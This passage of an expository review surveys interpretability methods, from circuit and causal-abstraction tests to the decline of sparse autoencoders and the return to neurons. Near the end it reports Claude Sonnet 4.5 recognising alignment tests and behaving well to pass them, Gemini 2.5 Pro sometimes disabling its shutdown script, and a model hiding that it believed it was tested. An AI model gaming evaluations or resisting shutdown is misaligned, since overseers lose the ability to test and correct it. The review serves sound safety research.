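- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of the others such that removing v makes a large difference once K is gone.

The last two definitions look indirect because they have to account for backup components. Suppose that components a and b each compute the right answer, and the model succeeds if either of them works. The circuit {a} is faithful but not complete, because removing a leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model still succeeds through b. The circuit {a, b} passes all three tests. Removing a makes no difference while b is present, but it does once b has been removed, so a counts as necessary.

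Wang and colleagues' circuit did not pass perfectly. They report that the criteria support their explanation but also point to gaps in it.

### What "removing" a component means

To remove a component, a researcher has to replace its output with something else, and the choice affects the score. Suppose the full model scores 10, of which the circuit contributes 7 and an outside component contributes 3 on every prompt. If the researcher sets the outside component to zero, the circuit scores 7 and looks 70% faithful. With the component's average output instead, the circuit scores 10 and looks perfect. Both choices are defensible, because the constant 3 is part of how the model reaches its score but doesn't depend on which name is repeated.

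The problem also arises in real experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Nanda in which activation patching results varied with the metric and with how the researchers corrupted the input. When researchers remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the removed component was unimportant.

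A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the prompts used to test it as well as on the removal method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to find a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 on prompts that mention two people. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts that mention three people.

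### Causal abstraction

The circuit criteria test which components matter, but not what each one computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to test claims about what components compute. The researcher writes the suspected algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with rules for how some determine others, and matches each variable to a place in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network.

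Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result in a component L, and then adds z. To test this, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but gives L the activation it had on another input. Suppose the first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (4, 5, 6). The network normally outputs 6 for the first input. If the hypothesis is right, L carries 4 + 5 = 9 after the intervention, the network adds the 3 from the first input, and the output is 12.

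An output of 12 would fit the hypothesis, but also two others. The table gives the output each hypothesis predicts for (1, 2, 3) when L's activation comes from (4, 5, 6) or (4, 0, 9).

| What L holds | L taken from (4, 5, 6) | L taken from (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 7 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

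The first swap does not distinguish the three partial sums, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). The second swap separates all six hypotheses. This is why the definition requires the prediction x′ + y′ + z to hold for every pair of inputs (x, y, z) and (x′, y′, z′).

Real networks seldom produce the predicted output after every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps that do, called interchange intervention accuracy. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the three-number example on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They could locate each number separately in the early layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y fit better than the other partial sums, but none fit fully, which suggests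 that the network does not work in the clean steps a person would use.

The hypothesis that the chosen part of the network holds the whole sum scored 100% at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial. If a researcher replaces everything that affects the output with its values from another input, the network will give that input's answer, however it computes the answer. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis is specific enough that it could have failed.

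Interchange interventions rule out claims that weaker methods would support. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge how one sentence logically relates to another. At nearly every location they examined, probes detected information about how the sentences' object phrases were related. Interchange interventions revealed only a few places where that information affected the answer.

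### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and coauthors proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022. It changes everything in the model that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true and checks whether the model still performs as well, whereas an interchange intervention changes something that should matter and checks for the predicted change in the output.

In the addition example, the hypothesis implies that L depends only on the sum of the first two numbers. While the network runs on (1, 2, 3), the researcher can replace L's activation with its activation on any other input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). The output should still be 6. If L held only x, the output would be 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, and if it held y + z, the output would be 1 + 0 + 8 = 9. The researcher draws replacements like this at random for each part of the network and measures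 how much of the original performance remains.

The test also catches hypotheses that leave something out, because it scrambles whatever they omit. But it cannot penalize a hypothesis for including irrelevant details. A hypothesis that counts every detail of the input as relevant passes automatically, because it leaves the researcher nothing to replace.

### The dispute over subspace patching

A network may spread a variable such as x + y over hundreds of neurons, each of which also has other functions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for such cases. DAS learns a rotation of the activations so that one or a few directions should behave like the variable. The researcher then swaps only the part of the activation that lies along those directions. DAS trains the rotation so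 that these swaps produce the outputs the hypothesis predicts, which means it searches for directions that do well on the same test that is meant to check the hypothesis.

Makelov and colleagues used a tiny network that copies its input to show what can go wrong. The network turns x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

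Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, matching the x = 5 run, even though h₃ is unchanged. This happens because h₁ differs between the two runs, and moving along the combined direction turns that difference into a change in h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a route that the network does not normally use.

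They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| DAS direction in the hidden neurons of layer 8 | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% |
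| All the hidden neurons of layer 8 | −8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% |

The residual stream is the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. The direction there hardly depends on the part of it that the network ignores, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a genuine representation of where the names stood. The direction in the hidden neurons gets most of its effect from activity that the network discards, and patching all of those neurons does not help. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect.

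Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same diagnostic to the toy network's real pathway, h₃. Patching h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 5. But part of the h₃ direction also counts as ignored, because certain joint changes in h₂ and h₃ cancel out. Without that part, the patch gives only 1.8, so the real pathway would also count as an illusion under the diagnostic. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that the roles in the toy network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer can swap them.

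Wu and colleagues also objected to the metric. The patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. But a model whose probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 still gives the same answer, even though it has lost about half its preference for that name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task like this, so three contributions of that size would change the answer.

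Wu and colleagues objected more strongly to a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which changed recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to learn to return the other fact's answer. This is as trivial as the hypothesis that a component holds the whole sum.

The two groups agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both found the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8 and hardly any sign of it in that layer's hidden neurons. Atticus Geiger, who coauthored the reply, became an author of the conference version of the original paper. The reply shows that removing the ignored part is not a reliable diagnostic by itself. It does not explain away the result with random weights, which serves the same purpose as the null models used against saliency maps. If a layer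 that has learned nothing contains a direction that passes the test, passing cannot show that the trained layer learned the variable.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, which is a simple kind of alignment map, meaning a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction does not require simple maps, and some researchers believe that networks store certain information in ways that no rotation could expose. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

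- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. If a layer retains all the information about the input, the map can recover the input, compute any variable in the hypothesis, and translate the result into an activation that makes the network give the predicted output.

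Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm for the two-names task with Pythia, a family of language models, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also succeeded with small trained models that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover because it assumes that the network can do the task.

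Testing on new material gave some protection, since the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Wu and colleagues had also insisted that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. Rotations gave more sensible results than flexible maps, since their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues could not turn these findings into a principled rule for how complex a map may be. Researchers had argued over the same question about probes without settling it.

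Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce false matches, which weakens the hope that restricting the maps to linear ones would solve the problem. A false match requires only that the network have one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output, provided that the inputs form tight enough clusters. A linear map can connect the two directions even if the network never does. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too.

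To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are." They then trained a map on Pythia that was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. On test sentences the map had not seen, swapping the supposed variable made the model favor plural verbs after feminine subjects.

Nobody would believe that rule, but their second case is more worrying because it tests a natural hypothesis, that the model stores whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues had included this variable in their benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. For 27 + 64, replacing "carry" with "don't carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed this test.

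When the researchers plotted the two dimensions the map used, the direction that separated carrying from not carrying was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real agreement between subject and verb, the two directions lined up. Deleting both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on them. The researchers admit that other components might have compensated for the loss, but together with the geometry, the small drop is good evidence that the map created the variable rather than finding it in the model.

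### Several explanations that all pass

A test may fail to single out one explanation even when it produces no false match. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out all the alternatives. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and coauthors tested for identifiability in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behavior, and several algorithms that aligned with the same network.

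The tiny copying network shows how this can happen. Wu and colleagues point out that a computation like x − x + x can count as copying x in two ways, depending on which terms someone cancels. Both descriptions are correct, since they make the same predictions for ordinary inputs and differ only in which parts count as the signal.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict the model's answers can use any description that predicts them well. An auditor who wants to delete a dangerous ability needs to know whether a second circuit will keep it working, which they cannot learn from a faithful circuit alone.

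### What a passed test supports

The mechanistic criteria have a clear advantage over attribution axioms because they let an experiment disprove a claim about a particular network. For example, a single swap that produces the wrong number disproves the claim that L holds x + y. Integrated Gradients satisfies its axioms on every network, so no particular heat map can be evidence against it.

But the standards for attribution and for mechanistic claims both state necessary conditions, and both leave the researcher with a choice that can determine the result. In attribution, the researcher chooses the baseline or the value function. To test a mechanistic claim, the researcher chooses what replaces a removed component, or how flexible the alignment map may be.

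| Test passed | What it supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution axioms | The method has the stated properties on every network they cover | Whether those properties suit the user's question |
| Activation patching | Changing this activation can change the output | Whether the model normally uses that route |
| Circuit faithfulness | These components are enough, for these prompts and this way of removing the rest | Whether another circuit would do as well |
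| Interchange interventions | The algorithm predicts the effects of the tested swaps | Whether the alignment map created the match |
| Causal scrubbing | The model can do without the details called irrelevant | Whether a more specific hypothesis would also pass |

The last column lists identification assumptions, the conditions under which passing the test would single out the proposed mechanism. Researchers can sometimes test these assumptions separately, for example by running DAS on a network with random weights.

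### Whether papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited whether mechanistic papers tell their readers what they are assuming. They picked ten papers, including those on the two-names circuit and the subspace illusion. One person coded each paper on four questions:

- How explicitly does the abstract make a causal claim?
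- Does the main text state the identification assumptions?
- Does the paper test whether its claim could be false?
- Does it offer a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions that would make it so?

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The coder found no full attempts at falsification and partial attempts in three papers. Five papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two did not substitute a score for assumptions, and both were written mainly to criticize existing methods.

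Two people then coded a larger sample of 30 papers. They again found no section on identification assumptions, and judged that 19 to 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts don't have sections, so finding no such section in them adds almost nothing to the result from the first ten papers.

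The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper stated its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a score instead. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognize, but vague coding rules would also have produced it. The audit is also careless in places. For example, it describes the two-names study as patching 10 attention heads, although the circuit has 26.

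Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and do not claim to estimate how common the problem is. Their audit of ten papers shows that prominent work has made causal claims without clearly stating what those claims depend on, which is why they want disclosure to become standard. In the larger sample, papers on activation patching were the least likely to use scores in place of assumptions. Two of seven did so, compared with all three papers on causal abstraction. Lin and Liu credit the work on illusions with making researchers who use patching more careful, which is plausible but hard to establish from ten abstracts.

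## How sparse autoencoders gained and lost favor in safety research

Few interpretability tools have attracted as much effort from AI safety researchers as sparse autoencoders did in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had spent much of 2024 working on them had concluded that the results did not justify the effort the field had put in.

### The superposition hypothesis

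Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a 2023 study in which Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

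Under the superposition hypothesis, a network fits in more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the list of activations in some layer, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than neurons, but on any one input almost all the aⱼ are zero.

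Two neurons can store three features this way, using the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). To check for a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −½ for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so all three features get the correct value. If the first two features are present together, each gets only ½, so the arrangement works well only when features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron's activation changes with all three features.

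If networks store features like this, a good explanation of an activation should be sparse, naming only the few features present. It should also contain enough information to reconstruct the activation, and each of its features should have a single meaning. Like the researchers who had relied on the attribution axioms, safety researchers used these criteria to argue for a method before anyone could check its explanations. But they had no theorem showing that only one set of features meets all three criteria.

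The idea had a precedent in neuroscience. Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that sparse coding could explain how simple cells in the visual cortex respond to images, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

### The training objective

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction, x̂. The learned directions are the SAE's estimates of the network's features, and there are often 16 to 64 times as many of them as there are activations in the layer. Standard training minimizes the average of

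‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some newer designs enforce sparsity directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero.

This formula does not measure meaning. Researchers expected single-meaning features to emerge because the superposition hypothesis implies that the true features give a sparse and accurate reconstruction. But other features may also give a sparse and accurate reconstruction.

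Suppose a network stores red, blue, circle and square as four perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input is a colored shape. An SAE with four features could learn those directions. A red circle would then activate two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the SAE could also learn one feature each for red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. If these directions also have length 1, a red circle activates a single feature at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, so training favors the second, even though the network stores color and shape separately.

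### Why reconstruction became the measure of progress

The first results were encouraging. SAEs trained on small language models in 2023 found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Within about a year, researchers had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Researchers then needed a way to tell whether a new SAE design was better than the last one. A computer can measure reconstruction error and count active features on millions of inputs, but a person has to judge whether a feature has one meaning. Because an SAE can always reconstruct better by using more features, researchers compared designs at the same sparsity, or plotted error against sparsity and tried to improve the whole curve. This gave any team a clear target, and several new designs met it.

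Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the usual way of reporting reconstruction made SAEs look better than they were. Researchers often replace a language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. Suppose this raises the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 1.5 to 2.0, while replacing the activations with zeros would raise it to 11.5. The SAE's increase is only 5% of the increase from zeros, so researchers would say that the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. But at that level, a rise of 0.5 makes the model much worse. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

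In the same discussion, Leo Gao, whose team had trained SAEs on GPT-4, largely agreed and proposed measuring not only reconstruction but also how well people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that researchers did not know how to evaluate an SAE's quality, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. People working on SAEs therefore doubted the main measure well before any large team gave up on the tool.

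### Interpretable features in random networks

Automated interpretability, in which language models label features and test the labels, seemed to provide the missing direct measure of meaning. Heap and colleagues tested whether its scores would also be high for an untrained network, much as Adebayo's team had done for saliency maps.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized versions of the same models. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a version of Llama 3.1 write a description of each. They then gave Llama passages with certain words marked, and it used the descriptions to judge whether the marked words had activated the feature. On the largest model, the results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped.

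A random network can produce interpretable features because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. It scrambles the numbers that represent "serendipitous," but the resulting pattern still differs from those for other words, so an SAE can find it and a language model can correctly describe the feature as responding to "serendipitous." In a control that supports this explanation, Heap and colleagues replaced every word's numbers with fresh random ones each time the word appeared, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

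SAEs can still be defended despite the study's results. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts should. In the randomized models, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The SAEs therefore captured a difference between the networks that the standard score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge that a random network performs a simple computation that preserves the structure of the text, and that an SAE may describe this computation accurately. Yona and Greenfeld had defended saliency maps in a similar way.

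Other experiments had given SAEs better results. Anthropic's 2023 study found that automated scores clearly separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap for small models than for large ones. In chess experiments, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data. A high average score on a large language model is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned, but it does not imply that every SAE feature is an artifact.

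*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists this result with similar failures of attribution, probing and causal analysis. It recommends that researchers treat any explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty.

### Planted features and partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues ran a known-answer test based on the superposition hypothesis. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined an average of about 20 to make each artificial activation. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each a dictionary of 3,200 features and the correct sparsity target. They scored reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for reconstruction no better than always guessing the average activation.

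When every feature was equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of them, BatchTopK, learned a close match for only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. The researchers then made some features far more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%.

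Some of that shortfall is unsurprising, because the rarest features appeared about three times in a million samples and any method would have had trouble learning them. It is more damaging that designs with nearly the same reconstruction score differed about fivefold in how many features they found. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a researcher working with one could not have used the score to tell which SAE to trust.

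Korznikov and colleagues next built SAEs that could not fully learn. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another did the same to the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The researchers trained these baselines on Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them with ordinary SAEs.

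| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing tests whether changing features precisely edits the model's behavior. If high scores on the four measures required meaningful features, the trained SAEs should have scored much higher.

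The soft-frozen baseline, however, is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a purely random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a good deal, so its success is weaker evidence about the metrics than the success of a fully frozen part would be. Even so, the comparison gives researchers an easy control that SAE studies had mostly lacked. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a minimum requirement for future work, not as proof that trained SAEs learn nothing.

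### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March 2025 and then cut back its SAE research. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) later explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had predicted a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than other classifiers, but this turned out to be mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

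In the December 2025 post, Nanda and colleagues write that they learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, which was their reason for studying them. They had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but could not say how much the improvement mattered. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they ask, "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" They think they would have made much faster progress with proxy tasks.

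A proxy task is a measurable task chosen because success on it would be evidence of progress toward a real safety goal. One example is a game in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. Reducing reconstruction error fails as a proxy because nobody could name a safety goal it would advance. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can also mislead when researchers optimize too hard for it.

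The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. It credits them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, extracting a hidden goal, and finding signs of planning. But when researchers already know what concept they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead. This is consistent with the earlier AxBench results, in which simple methods beat SAEs when the user specified the concept in advance.

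### Steering against evaluation awareness

In the post's motivating example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a steering vector for evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%.

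The day after the post appeared, Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and opened with this case, which he said had influenced his thinking. It showed that researchers could use interpretability to repair a safety test for a frontier model before release, without reverse-engineering the model. It was also evidence against SAEs, which did not beat the simpler steering method on this task, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of work.

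The 8% is only a rough estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test. The vector only partly removed evaluation awareness, so the true rate could be higher. Changing activations can also disturb a model in unintended ways, so the steering might have caused some of the misbehavior. Comparing the result with the effect of unrelated vectors of the same strength would help separate these possibilities. But the test had stopped working, and the intervention gave strong evidence that the original 0% was unreliable.

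A second example comes from one of the team's own experiments, in which the researchers did not need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods before more elaborate ones.

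### The case for continuing ambitious reverse engineering

The team now considers near-complete reverse engineering of a network far out of reach but doesn't rule out eventual success. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the most important discoveries may come from open-ended research that looks unproductive for a long time. Members of the team disagree about how much of that research to support. The post argues that more researchers should move toward practical problems, not that everyone should.

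One researcher replied that the most important breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton could hardly have predicted the effects of understanding mechanics before working out the theory. The researcher also worried that if safety researchers pursue only modest improvements, they may forget that a deep understanding of intelligence was ever a goal. Others in the discussion answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risk from AI even if they never solve the problem completely.

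The Newton example shows that useful science can begin without a practical goal, but it doesn't help anyone decide which current project deserves years of patience. As a compromise, Nanda and colleagues propose letting researchers explore freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, after which they must show that their findings improve performance on a real task. This is a sensible check on a new idea, but two weeks is short for a method that needs years of development, and SAEs would have been hard to judge that quickly in 2023.

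Lindsey's team, by contrast, starts from an interesting behavior and tries many tools until it understands what is happening, according to Nanda and colleagues. They say it uses objective tasks mainly to validate the finding at the end. The steering work on Sonnet 4.5 came from this team, so open-ended exploration can also produce results needed for an audit.

### A challenge to the original evidence

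After Google DeepMind's researchers questioned whether SAEs were useful enough, Nick Cammarata questioned in October 2026 whether SAEs had ever been necessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, worked with Chris Olah at OpenAI on the original evidence for superposition and now believes that they misread it.

Cammarata thinks the well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share. The first published example of superposition was a circuit in the same model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had thought the network was storing the car feature there in a form that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit in which this happens.

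Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. With newer design features that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of them were, although the size of the model and its training data stayed the same. A shortage of neurons therefore cannot explain why the original neurons were hard to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons, those versions should have done so the most.

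These experiments weaken the case for superposition in image classifiers. For language models, which have to represent far more concepts, the essay relies on preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far into the weaker activations a researcher looks.

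Cammarata argues that neurons grow by branching out, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Someone who sees only the finished neuron could invent a chain like this for almost any pair of concepts, so calling a neuron's jobs "related" requires care. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. Cammarata says they do in the cases he has examined.

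Two follow-up projects tested the idea on language models in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion study from Goodfire that Cammarata coauthored, concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports the study's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The same post points out that outsiders cannot know whether the techniques work on the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are secret.

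Shone and Dunlap (2026) carried out the other project, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, through Anthropic's fellowship program. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, and in both cases pushes the model toward the word "John," for John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so reading any single neuron gives only part of the explanation.

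Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. SAE researchers had been slow to collect this kind of evidence. The results suggest that neurons may be a useful starting point whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true.

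The critics mostly dispute how much follows from Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall outlook.

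Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a researcher can describe what most neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work while his company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. His interest could bring money and staff to the study of neurons long before anyone knows whether Cammarata is right.

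### Anthropic's priorities in 2026

Anthropic kept using SAEs after Google DeepMind cut back on them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described them as "a valuable tool" in a post about a new variant. By then, the company also had natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these helped diagnose problems during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, including cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark that asks AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines.

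The new tool shares a weakness with SAEs, since its training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods and scored the tool on a task close to its intended use. An auditor can also read a paragraph much more easily than a list of numbered features that each need a label.

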